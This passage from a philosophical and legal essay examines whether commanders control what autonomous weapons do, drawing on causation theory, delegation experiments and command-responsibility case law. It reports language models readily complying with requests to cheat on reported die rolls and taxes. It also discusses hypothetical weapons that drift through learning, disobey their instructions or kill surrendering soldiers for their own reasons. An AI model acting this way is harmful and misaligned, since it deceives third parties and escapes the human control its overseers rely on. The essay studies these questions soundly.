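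Campaigners could make an exception for systems that only destroy missiles. The scattering weapons are harder for them because the answer depends on what counts as one attack. Wood points out that in international law an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort rather than a single strike. This helps him against critics who count every impact as an attack, but it also weakens his charge that demanding control over individual attacks amounts to a ban. If destroying the tanks in D-14 during one night is a single attack, the commander who planned it may well control an individual attack.

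The two sides disagree about how much one human decision can cover. A decision to fire at a particular building covers a few seconds and a place that someone has observed, while a decision to send a weapon over a large region for a week covers many encounters that nobody could have foreseen. Wood accepts that greater distance in space and time requires more extensive precautions, but he denies that distance in itself removes control. He says the opposite view would also rule out long-range artillery and anti-tank mines. Artillery is the weaker comparison, because a human normally chooses what to fire at, whereas a mine is triggered by whatever comes along. According to Wood, even one critic, Sauer, is beginning to accept this sort of argument for mines designed to attack only tanks.

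The surrendering column illustrates the campaigners' worry. Limits set in advance can exclude types of object and the places where those objects are likely to be, but they are much less effective when someone's status changes after the launch. Soldiers can surrender anywhere they might be fighting, so no choice of region would reliably protect them. A weapon that recognized only tanks might spare a column on foot, but a tank's crew can surrender too. A shorter mission would reduce the risk without removing it. Wood would say the remaining risk has to be justified before acting, just as the grenade thrower has to justify the risk that civilians are in the building. Someone who controlled the individual attack might see the surrender and call off the attack.

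### Two assumptions about the machine

Wood's argument assumes that the weapon does not learn while in use. He says in a note that it is crucial for humans to have ultimate control over the weapon's program, which rules out systems that learn in the field, and he suggests in his conclusion that nobody should deploy such systems. Yet he says he controls his clever thermostat, which seems to keep learning while in use.

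The two claims are compatible if learning undermines some limits and not others. However much the thermostat learns, it can only heat or cool an office, just as Matthias's elevator can't leave its shaft. Learning won't let a weapon with fuel for an hour fly for two, but it can change what the weapon recognizes as a tank. Suppose the weapon could tell tanks from cars when the commander launched it near a busy road, and then adjusted its target recognition after each attack. The commander relied on its ability to tell them apart, which it may have since lost.

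In Holmström's model, underestimating a manager's bias can make delegating worse than not delegating. If the head office believes the bias is 0.1, it sets a cap of 0.9. If the bias is really 0.4, the office's expected loss is about 0.102, compared with 0.083 if it decided alone. Overestimating the bias is less serious. A cap of 0.6 on a manager whose bias is only 0.1 produces an expected loss of about 0.027, which is still much better than not delegating. This favors strict limits on a delegate who might be more biased than expected.

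He and colleagues show that their rule still gives the best worst-case guarantee if the principal knows only the largest bias the delegate could have, even if the bias varies with the circumstances. By analogy, people could control a learning weapon by setting limits if someone could guarantee how far its behavior would drift. Matthias doubted that tests could provide such a guarantee for a system that keeps learning.

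Wood also assumes that machines are not agents. He states this at the outset and does not argue for it at length, though he knows it departs from the usual language of computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook describes artificial intelligence as building "agents that do the right thing", where people define the right thing by giving the agent an objective.

Much of his account would still hold if he were wrong about this. The manager in Holmström's model has aims of his own, and limiting his choices still helps the head office. But the model requires that the manager cannot get around the cap, for instance by disguising some of his spending. An aircraft that runs out of fuel will come down whether or not it has aims, but an instruction to attack only tanks restrains a weapon only as long as the weapon follows it. If a machine could form aims of its own and act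 against its instructions, as Sparrow imagines, a commander could rely on the physical limits but not on the target profile.

Wood's claim about authorship depends much more heavily on the assumption. He says that the people whose will a machine extends remain the authors of everything it brings about, and he can say this easily because he thinks no other agent could be the author. If the drone makes decisions, even in Himmelreich's thin sense, Wood needs a further argument that the commander is still the author of the deaths.

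## Whether another decision-maker in between breaks control

If the drone decides, we have to explain how its decision affects the commander's control over the outcome. Many people feel that once somebody else makes a free choice, the result is that person's doing, and whoever acted earlier only provided the opportunity. If a man leaves a ladder in his yard and a burglar uses it to reach a neighbor's window, the man seems to have little to do with the burglary, although it would not have happened without his ladder. A principal might try to say the same about anything a delegate chooses to do.

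### A free act as a break in the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned this feeling into a principle in their book *Causation in the Law*. They argue that if a second person's free, deliberate and informed act brings about a harm, the first person normally did not cause it. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of someone who wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. But if a passer-by throws the walker in, we naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by.

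The break is a metaphor, which Honoré traces to the way we explain events. When we ask why something happened, we usually stop once we find an abnormal event or someone who meant it to happen. An unusual condition that already existed does not count as a break. If a man with an abnormally thin skull dies from a light blow, the person who hit him caused his death.

Honoré also argues that people need this way of attributing results to people. A student could not have passed her exam without her parents, her teachers, her doctor and whoever paid for her studies. If they were all credited with her success as much as she was, it would not be specially hers, and he thinks people would lose some of their sense of personal identity. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds that experiments on how people judge causes support both parts of the theory, about abnormal events and about choices.

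Critics object that the principle is too vague to decide hard cases. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a hospital then gives her the wrong treatment. The critics would ask whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of such mistakes, rather than whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the causal chain. They also see no good reason for the standards of good explanation to determine who is responsible. This second objection is strong in cases of delegation. A lender who hires a man with a history of violence to collect a debt can't treat the resulting beating as an outside intervention, because the main risk of hiring him was that he would choose violence.

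Hart and Honoré make exceptions for threats, lies and authority. In their view, a person who uses any of these may cause someone else to commit a crime, while a person who merely encourages it does not. A commander's order uses authority, so if a pilot bombs a compound because the commander ordered it, the pilot's decision need not break the chain. The case is less clear when the order leaves the choice of target to the pilot. The commander's authority explains why the pilot is patrolling the region and looking for targets, but not why he picks this column. On this reading, the pilot's discretion breaks the chain between the commander and the bombing, which is close to Himmelreich's view that the commander controls a risk but not the particular outcome.

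But the principle is about who caused a harm, not who controlled the outcome. When a diner asks her neighbor for the salt, he passes it freely, deliberately and knowingly. She still controls whether it arrives, because he would pass it if she asked and wouldn't if she didn't. Free acts are often easy to predict, and a delegate's freedom reduces the principal's control only if the delegate might use it to do something other than what the principal asked.

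### Producing an effect and making it depend on you

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that "cause" covers two different relations. One event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event *produces* another if it helps bring the other about through a continuous series of steps in space and time. The two relations usually occur together, but Hall describes a bombing in which only dependence holds. Suzy is flying toward her target. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have received orders to attack Suzy and would have stopped her. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but he did not help produce it, because no physical process connects him to Suzy, who knows nothing about him.

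A commander who orders an attack is usually not in Billy's position. The order reaches the drone by radio, the drone takes off, and each event causes the next until the bombs fall. Hall holds that production is transitive, so if the order helps to produce the drone's decision, and that decision helps to produce the deaths, then the order helps to produce the deaths, even though another decision-maker comes in between.

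But commanders can be in Billy's position. Suppose a drone has already selected the column and will attack unless the commander cancels the strike within a minute, and the commander does nothing. Or suppose friendly fighters, unaware of the mission, are about to shoot the drone down, and the commander calls them home. In both cases the bombing depends on the commander, but the commander does not produce it in Hall's sense.

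Neither of these commanders seems to have less control than one who gives an order. Similarly, someone who opens a sluice gate only removes what was holding the water back, but still controls whether the field floods. So the kind of control at issue requires dependence, not production. This holds even if Hall is wrong to count dependence as a kind of causation. *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021) argues that only production is causation, while Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that both notions describe a single underlying causal reality. On the first view, the commander who calls the fighters home does not cause the bombing, but could have prevented it just as easily.

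The reserve commander creates the opposite situation, in which the first commander's order produces the bombing but the bombing does not depend on it. Himmelreich's definition is based on dependence, while Braham and van Hees's test of contribution is closer to production.

Dependence is also easier to lose along a chain of decisions, because it is not transitive. Suppose a colonel is about to attack a town from the south when a general tells him to attack from the north instead. He does, and the town falls. Once the northern attack is underway, it is too late for any other attack, so the town's fall depends on the northern attack, which in turn depends on the general's instruction. But without the instruction, the colonel would have taken the town from the south. The general therefore determined how the town fell, but not whether it fell. His control was limited because the colonel already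 planned to attack, and the same would be true if the colonel were a machine following a program.

### Acting through a proxy

Sometimes a delegate's act counts as the principal's own. When a company's lawyers file for bankruptcy on its behalf, the company has filed for bankruptcy. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains this by the delegate's role. A spokesperson's statement counts as her group's announcement because the group has authorized her and the audience accepts that she speaks for it. If either condition were missing, she would be speaking only for herself.

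The proxy may have a lot of discretion. In one of Ludwig's examples, an investor gives someone a power of attorney to manage his money as she thinks best. When she buys shares in his name, he counts as buying them. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares. Likewise, if a club lets its president hire staff and the president hires John Smith, the club has hired John Smith, though its members never intended to hire him in particular.

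These examples show another way in which doing something differs from controlling it. The drone's commander can control a risk without personally bombing anyone. The investor has bought shares in a firm he may never have heard of, though whether he bought them was not up to him. He controlled the arrangement, since he could have kept the money himself or given different instructions, but the purchase counts as his because of a legal and social convention.

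Such conventions work only for certain actions. A purchase exists partly because people accept it as one, but a bomb kills people regardless of what anyone accepts. Ludwig points out that many ordinary verbs also don't apply to acting through someone else, so you can't butter your bread by having another person do it. An army's rules may determine on whose behalf a pilot dropped a bomb, but they can't give a commander any more influence over where it lands.

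Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, adds that principals can authorize only what they are themselves entitled to do. If someone orders Brian to kill Scott and Brian obeys, that person has not killed Scott by proxy, because nobody can authorize a murder. Presumably the same is true of an order to bomb soldiers known to be surrendering. Garcia-Godinez treats such orders as a different relationship, in which one person assigns another a task or forces them to do it. He doesn't present this as a way to escape responsibility. So proxy agency is a better account of companies and their lawyers than of the cases in which people most want to hold a commander responsible.

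It is also doubtful that a machine could be a proxy. Garcia-Godinez requires the principal and the proxy to be agents with intentions who accept their roles, and he says that a dog can't be its owner's proxy. But Ludwig allows objects to have social functions too, as a royal seal does. If a program buys shares through its owner's account and the market accepts the purchase, the owner has bought them, even if the program, like the seal, has no intentions.

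### Whether a machine's decision is free

Hart and Honoré's principle requires an act that is free, deliberate and informed. The drone in Himmelreich's story wrongly classifies the surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets, so its decision is not informed. A human pilot who honestly made the same mistake would not meet this requirement either.

Sparrow's weapon is a harder case because it understands that the soldiers are surrendering and kills them for its own reasons. Nobody has threatened it, deceived it or told it to kill these soldiers. If that is enough for freedom, the weapon acts freely. But freedom in this sense can't settle who is responsible, since Sparrow's child assassin might also have it, and we wouldn't hold only the child responsible.

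Honoré defends the principle on the ground that stopping at a free choice allows people to regard certain successes and failures as their own. A weapon that isn't a person has no sense of identity for the principle to protect. If, as Sparrow thinks, it can't be responsible either, then stopping at its choice leaves nobody responsible for the deaths. This is a reason not to extend the principle to machines, at least until there are machines that we should treat as persons. It also weakens Sparrow's claim that, because the weapon could have chosen another target, the commander is not responsible.

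A machine's behavior might still break the causal chain if, like a freak storm, it is abnormal. The case of the thin skull suggests that if the drone already couldn't recognize surrender when the commander launched it, the defect was an existing condition and doesn't break the chain, however unusual it was. Whether the commander is to blame then depends on what the commander knew or should have found out. If the drone instead lost this ability by learning during the mission, the loss was a later event, which could break the chain if it was abnormal enough. But a commander who knew that the drone would keep learning could hardly claim that a change in its behavior was abnormal.

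### Experiments on delegation

Several experiments have tested how people act and feel when someone else carries out their decisions. They measured blame, conduct and the feeling of being in charge, which are not the same as control. In some of them, though, it is possible to work out how much control the participants had and compare it with how they behaved.

The economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) used a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, principals in this experiment tended to choose the delegates who would give away the least, and donations fell. A principal who picks such a delegate can largely determine how selfish the result will be without having to refuse anyone money. But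 delegation does not always make people more selfish. The same paper reports that delegating to artificial agents had the opposite effect in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) let one participant choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to a delegate. Others could then punish them. Delegating was an effective way to shift the blame for an unfair division onto the delegate. This is roughly what we would expect from Hart and Honoré's principle, since the delegate was free to choose the fair division. But this result shows only whom people blame. A principal who can tell which delegates will be unfair might escape punishment while having almost as much control as someone who chooses directly.

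Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, studied how people feel when they order harm. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button to send an order to give, or not give, another person a real, mildly painful electric shock. They earned five cents for each shock. As commanders, they decided freely on each of 60 trials, and either a human or a simple robot carried out their orders. As intermediaries, they passed the experimenter's orders on to a human, and half of those orders were to give a shock.

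Among the 38 participants analyzed, commanders ordered an average of about 24 shocks in 60 trials, whether a human or a robot would deliver them. They rated their responsibility at 81 percent when a human delivered the shocks and 82 percent when a robot did, though the data were inconclusive about whether these ratings really differed. When the same people were intermediaries, the rating fell to 56 percent.

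The human and the robot always did as they were told, so commanders had the same control over the shocks in both cases. Intermediaries could also prevent a shock, because the human would have obeyed them if they had pressed the other button. Ten participants admitted to refusing to pass on some of the orders. The intermediaries' lower ratings may show that people feel less responsible when someone else made the decision, but they don't show that the intermediaries were unable to prevent the shocks.

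The second part of the work measured the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. People with a stronger sense of agency tend to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter, so researchers can measure the feeling indirectly by asking participants to estimate that interval. Commanders and intermediaries did not differ on this measure, whether a human or a robot carried out the order.

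In an earlier experiment, reported in *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) found that the sense of agency fell both in people who gave shocks under orders and in the people who gave those orders. This feeling is probably not a reliable guide to control, because it is more plausible that people can feel detached from something they control than that both people lost some control over the shock.

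In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

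| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | 75% |
| They chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The shares were similar in a second study of 801 people, about half of whom chose to use the program when they had the option. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without telling it exactly what to do.

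But people using the dial had no less control over the amount of cheating. The program kept changing rolls at random until the total matched the setting, so turning the dial all the way to profit guaranteed a report of ten sixes, just as an explicit rule would have. At settings in between, people controlled how much the program would cheat but not which rolls it would misreport. They were in a small, harmless version of the commander's position, and most were willing to choose a result that few of them would have reported themselves.

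In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model, and 975 others served as the human delegates. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. When Köbis and colleagues passed on requests to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 percent. But about half of the human delegates refused and reported honestly, even though they were paid to follow instructions.

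Another study replaced the die with income that participants had earned and had to declare for a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans obeyed roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, while machines obeyed about 95 percent in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task. Adding a line to the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade the model to misreport reduced cheating the most. The models came out in 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

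These figures come closer to measuring control than the others because they show how often the delegate did what the principal asked. Someone who wanted a false report was much more likely to get it from one of these models than from a person. The human delegates reduced the principal's control only because many of them refused. If they had all been as obedient as the models, they would still have decided just as freely, and the principal would have had nearly as much control over the report as someone who filled it in alone.

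## What a chain of command adds

Many of the human delegates in Köbis and colleagues' study refused to cheat, which limited their principals' control over the report. Armies try hard to prevent refusals by training soldiers to obey orders, replacing those who won't, monitoring the rest and punishing them for breaking the rules. A superior therefore has means of control over subordinates that an ordinary principal lacks, although subordinates still make their own decisions.

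Under international criminal law, the two main ways a superior can be guilty of a subordinate's crime are by using the subordinate to commit it and by failing to prevent or punish it. *Control by orders* is the power to get something done by telling subordinates to do it. *Control by supervision* is the power to stop or punish subordinates who do wrong, even if nobody ordered what they did.

### Control by orders

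In German law, someone who hires a killer is normally an instigator of the murder, and only the killer, who chose freely to commit it, is a perpetrator. The person behind a crime becomes a perpetrator by forcing someone else to carry it out or exploiting that person's mistake. In 1963, soon after Adolf Eichmann's trial, the jurist Claus Roxin argued that people who command certain organizations are perpetrators too.

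Roxin concluded that an official who sends a killing order down through a ministry or an army controls the crime, even though the subordinate who carries it out acts freely and is fully responsible. His reason was that the members of such an organization are replaceable. If one subordinate refuses, someone else will take over, whereas a person whose hired killer changes his mind has to find another, and the victim may survive. Roxin called this form of control *Organisationsherrschaft*, or control through an organization.

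Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied a version of the idea to killings on the East German border. Guards shot people trying to escape to the West, and others died after setting off mines or automatic guns. According to a judgment in the legal database Lexploria, prosecutors put the number of dead at 264, while another count reached 938. A Berlin court convicted three members of East Germany's National Defense Council of instigating or assisting killings. On appeal, BGH (1994) ruled that they were perpetrators, although the guards were also fully responsible. BGH (1999) extended this reasoning to members of the Politburo, the ruling party's leadership.

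The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule. Article 25(3)(a) covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible." The court's judges drew on Roxin's work to interpret these words in the *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2008) against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. Prosecutors accused the two men of leading militias that attacked the village of Bogoro, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2003.

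The judges required a hierarchical organization whose members obey orders almost automatically. Members may obey this way because they are replaceable, but the judges thought violent training could have the same effect, for instance if a militia abducts children and drills them to shoot, pillage and rape. A leader with such control "essentially decides whether and how the crime would be committed."

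This comes close to Himmelreich's definition, on which a person controls an outcome if it would occur whenever the person gave the order and never otherwise. Replaceable subordinates help to meet the first condition, because the outcome still occurs if one of them refuses. They don't help to meet the second, which fails if a reserve commander would have given the same order.

Replaceability also establishes control over some outcomes better than others. A border guard who saw someone climbing the fence could aim wide, and the person might escape before a more willing guard arrived. Although the leaders in Berlin didn't control whether that particular person died, they controlled whether everyone who tried to cross had to face mines, automatic guns and guards with orders to shoot, and over many attempts this made some deaths practically certain. The court nevertheless treated them as perpetrators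 of particular killings. It relied less on replaceability than on the routines that an order from the top sets in motion. That account describes how the border worked more realistically, but it sets a looser standard for control.

In the Congolese case, Ngiti and Lendu fighters were unlikely to obey a leader from the other ethnic group, so neither leader could have directed the whole attack alone. The International Criminal Court held that people share control over a crime if each has an essential task and could frustrate the crime by not performing it. Two officers who must both turn their keys to launch a Minuteman missile share control over the launch in the same way.

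The 2008 decision established only that there was enough evidence for a trial. The court acquitted Ngudjolo in 2012. It convicted Katanga in 2014, but as an accessory, because the judges were not satisfied that his militia was the kind of apparatus Roxin had described. Real armed groups may obey orders less reliably than Roxin's theory requires.

How far to extend the doctrine is also disputed. Kretschmer describes it as a struggle between the leader's domination of the organization and the freedom of those who carry out the crime. German courts have applied it to businesses as well as to governments and organized crime, although companies, unlike criminal gangs, mostly operate within the law. An employee who gets an illegal instruction from a lawful company can usually refuse, report it or resign, so automatic compliance is harder to argue.

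### Control by supervision

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, when they massacred civilians in Manila and killed prisoners of war. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control them. Nobody presented evidence that he had ordered the killings or known about them (Oimann and Salatino, 2025). He said that his communications and command structure had broken down, and that he would have punished the killers harshly if he had known.

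The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand, with two justices dissenting. One of them, Frank Murphy, objected that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's ability to command and had then charged him with failing to command. If Yamashita was telling the truth, he had no control over what his troops did, despite his rank.

Later courts have asked what a superior could actually do. The leading case concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required *effective control*, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Prosecutors had argued that substantial influence over people should be enough. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, an important figure in the area who had no such power over the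 guards. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon 2016) cites the 2001 appeal judgment for the rule that customary law requires effective control. The tribunal drew much the same line between control and influence as Himmelreich does, but applied it to power over people rather than outcomes.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute builds on this test. Besides having effective control, the superior must have known about the crimes, or been at fault for not knowing, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against them. A military commander is at fault if they *should have known*, but a civilian superior is at fault only if they consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

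The court applied Article 28 to Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia went to the Central African Republic in 2002 to defend its president. His soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists the evidence of effective control that the trial judges thought relevant, including whether troops followed the commander's orders and whether he could discipline them, withdraw them and control their weapons, communications and money. The judges convicted Bemba in 2016.

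In 2018 the appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority said the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties a distant commander faces in investigating soldiers in another country. It also held that commanders need not take every measure that someone can think of afterwards. The majority did not decide whether Bemba had effective control. Its reasoning implies that a superior who was able to do something about crimes may still not be guilty, if it was unreasonable to expect them to do more than they did.

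### The superior who would step in

A superior with effective control may have no part in what subordinates do from day to day. The father running beside his son's bicycle did none of the riding, but would have caught the boy if he had begun to fall. Philip Pettit calls this kind of control *virtual*. He introduced the idea to explain how self-interest can control what people do even though they rarely think about it. They follow habit and custom as long as this serves their interests well enough, but if it stops doing so, they notice and change what they do.

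A person has virtual control if they can notice when things go wrong, have the power to correct them, and are disposed to use that power. Effective control requires only the power. A commander who learns of a massacre and could stop it by radio, but does nothing, has effective control over the troops but not virtual control, because the commander is not disposed to intervene. Command responsibility exists mainly to punish such superiors. In Pettit's terms, the law gives everyone with effective control a duty to exercise virtual control.

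The ability to punish is harder to count as control, because a superior can punish a killing only after it has happened. But soldiers who expect punishment are less likely to kill another prisoner, and a commander who investigates learns which soldiers to keep away from prisoners.

Superiors can have the power to intervene but fail to notice that they should, as happened in a case from Iraq. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman recounts how a soldier named Steven Green left his post with three others to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a mental health screening form, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis." Nobody ordered the murders. Schieman blames Green fully for them, but also blames his superiors, who had overwhelming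 evidence that he couldn't be trusted to kill only lawful targets and left him on duty with a rifle.

Schieman thinks the same reasoning answers Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. A commander who knows, or ought to know, that a weapon can't discriminate must not give it a task that requires discrimination. The analogy works well for a weapon with known defects, but less well for one that has passed every test, since no one had warned its commander of anything.

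### Machines as subordinates

A machine seems an ideal subordinate for someone who wants to control outcomes by giving orders. It needs no threats or brutal training, and if it breaks down, another machine of the same type can replace it. But it can't be punished, and if humans are off the loop, nobody can stop it.

| What a superior can do | Human soldier | Weapon with a human on the loop | Weapon with humans off the loop |
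|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on obedience to an unlawful order | Often, but some soldiers refuse | Yes, unless its design prevents it | Yes, unless its design prevents it |
| Stop a wrongful attack under way | If the superior is in contact | If the supervisor notices in time | No |
| Punish the attacker afterwards | Yes | No | No |
| Prevent the same attacker from repeating the error | Usually | Yes | Yes, once it has returned |

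East Germany used both guards and automatic guns on its border. A guard could miss on purpose out of mercy, whereas an automatic gun fired at whoever set it off. The guns gave the leaders more control by orders than the guards did, and removed the last person who might have prevented a death.

Roxin's theory explains how a leader can be a perpetrator when a free and responsible person does the killing. Lawyers don't need it to hold someone responsible for using a machine to commit a crime, because the law has an older way of dealing with people who act through someone who isn't responsible. The legal scholar Neha Jain applies it to autonomous weapons. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) illustrates it with a woman called Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is an *innocent agent*, and Grace is guilty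 of the murder. Similarly, a commander who sends out a drone to kill surrendering soldiers would be guilty of killing them, even if the drone chose when to fire.

This doctrine applies only if Grace intends the death or knows that it will happen. The commander of the patrolling drone did not intend it to bomb the surrendering column or know that it would. Under the invented figures given earlier, each mission had a 2 percent chance of a wrongful bombing.

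The chain of command changes what people know about such a risk. Under the Rome Statute, a person who doesn't want a consequence still legally intends it if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. No commander of a single mission is aware that the drone *will* bomb people wrongfully, because it probably won't. But the general who approves a thousand of these missions can expect about 20 wrongful bombings, and at least one is almost certain. This alone wouldn't make the general a war criminal, since every army that fights can expect to make some honest mistakes. However, the general has to justify a number of deaths, not just a small risk that someone will die.

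### Command responsibility for a weapon

Command responsibility looks more promising than innocent agency when a weapon does something its commander didn't intend, because it covers superiors who should have known about a crime and failed to act. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander can have effective control over an autonomous weapon, since the commander can direct, limit, replace and withdraw it. They also think a machine can commit a forbidden act, such as attacking civilians, and that this is enough for the superior to be liable, even though the machine has no guilty mind.

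Spadaro disagrees, pointing out that commanders direct and withdraw every kind of weapon, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates. Command responsibility covers people's authority over other people, who can understand the law and fear punishment. It also makes the superior liable for a subordinate's crime, so it requires a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse such as diminished mental capacity, whose superior may still be liable. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional for soldiers, whereas a machine can never have the mental state that a crime requires.

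Her argument is persuasive as an account of existing law, but one part of it is weaker as an argument about control. She says that a superior who can never punish a machine, or hand it over to prosecutors, has no effective control over it. But the test she quotes from the Bemba trial is the ability to prevent crimes *or* repress them *or* report them to the authorities. Someone who can call off a drone's attack can prevent it, and also has virtual control if they are watching and willing to act. The law could accept all of this and still decline to call the drone a subordinate.

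Being unable to punish a weapon does not necessarily weaken a superior's control either. Spadaro argues that reprogramming a weapon is not punishment, because it can hardly serve purposes such as retribution and deterrence. But reprogramming may be more useful than punishment for controlling future attacks, because engineers can correct a fault in every copy of the weapon, whereas punishing one soldier may not deter another. The engineers have to find the fault first, however, and Spadaro notes that some learning systems produce results without any explanation.

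In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting command responsibility and the rules on accessories to the new weapons. The main difficulty is deciding how much a commander should have foreseen. According to Danaher, Jain distinguishes machines that act for reasons of their own, much as people do, from machines whose behavior depends on unpredictable sensor data and on probabilities. Command responsibility deals more easily with the first kind, as long as they act rationally and predictably. For the second kind, a court would have to decide whether the commander must have foreseen roughly the attack that occurred or only some wrongful attack. If foreseeing any risk were enough, every commander who used such a weapon would be liable when it went wrong, because every weapon carries some risk. Danaher notes that this could deter armies from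 using the weapons, which opponents of the weapons would welcome.

Spadaro adds that command responsibility still applies to the people around the machine. If an operator deliberately uses a drone to kill civilians and a superior learns of it and does nothing, both are liable in the ordinary way. The doctrine fails only when no human has committed a crime for the superior to prevent or punish.

### Supervision from mission to mission

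In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should see the behavior of self-driving cars and military robots as part of a collaboration in which a human is in charge, rather than ask what a robot does on its own. He accepts that these machines are agents of a kind, but they pursue goals that people have given them, and people supervise them and can stop or change them. Likewise, if an adult and a child rob a bank together, and the adult planned the robbery and supervises the child, the adult is responsible even if the child does most of the work.

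Much here depends on what "supervises" means. The adult in the bank can tell the child to stop, but nobody can give orders to a drone that is off the loop. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, a 2025 paper, treats this difference as decisive and argues for prohibiting weapons that are out of human reach after launch, while accepting some that a human can override. Nyholm defines supervision more broadly, to include deciding whether to keep using a machine and whether to update it. In this sense, people can supervise an off-the-loop weapon by examining what it did on one mission before they send it on the next.

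How much control a chain of command provides depends on how fast supervisors learn of mistakes. If headquarters hears of the first wrongful bombing immediately and grounds every drone of that type, the thousand missions will include only one wrongful bombing instead of about 20. If another 50 missions go ahead before the news arrives, there will be one more on average. Supervisors then have virtual control over how often the weapon kills the wrong people, but no control over whether it kills the first group. They also lose most of the lawful attacks, because they will ground the drones after about 50 missions on average. If nobody reports the mistakes, or if the people on the ground can't make themselves heard, supervisors lose this control entirely.

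In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in 2021, makes this kind of supervision central by defining meaningful human control as the control that a responsible commander needs. The weapon's design must let commanders understand what it can and can't do, limit at least where and for how long it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. The first two requirements are close to Wood's view that people control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand. Wood says less about investigation, which provides a way to learn from an attack that nobody could stop. Miller thinks commanders don't control each pull of a soldier's trigger, so requiring direct control over each of a weapon's attacks would demand more than the law requires of commanders of human troops.

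The comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons is incomplete, because an absent commander can rely on a soldier to see that the enemy is surrendering. If a weapon can't recognize surrender, only the commander could have taken account of it. Saxon doubts that criminal law can do much about this once weapons act too fast for people to supervise, because prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. He recommends designing weapons to work as a team with their human operators and holding states responsible for what the weapons do.

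Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks whether people could instead authorize a weapon's actions through a kind of contract, settled before events that are too fast or too slow for them to follow. Such a contract could record who agreed to what, which would help establish responsibility afterwards. But it wouldn't give anyone virtual control during the attack, because nobody would be there to notice if the situation no longer matched what they had agreed.

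### Sharing responsibility between ranks

One person rarely does all the work of supervision. A manufacturer may update an autonomous weapon, a general approve its use and a captain launch it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) treats this division as a reason for confidence. An army's hierarchy distributes responsibility between decision-makers at different levels and limits what each may decide, so a private does not choose which war to fight or which town to attack. He argues that if an autonomous weapon works within the same hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does.

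Sparrow could answer that dividing responsibility among people who didn't control the weapon's choice doesn't give any of them control over it. But Schulzke argues that a soldier's choice was never the only decision that mattered. Someone who bombs the wrong building may have been following a target list, rules of engagement and a flight plan that other people wrote. The same people can write these for a drone, and each can be responsible for their own part.

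Each person involved may assume that someone else has dealt with the problem. That happened in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, in which the programmers knew a weapon's limits but only the commanders accepted responsibility for its use. A chain of command can partly remedy this. Miller explains that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. This duty applies at every level of command, so an army can at least assign someone to ask the programmers about the weapon's limits.

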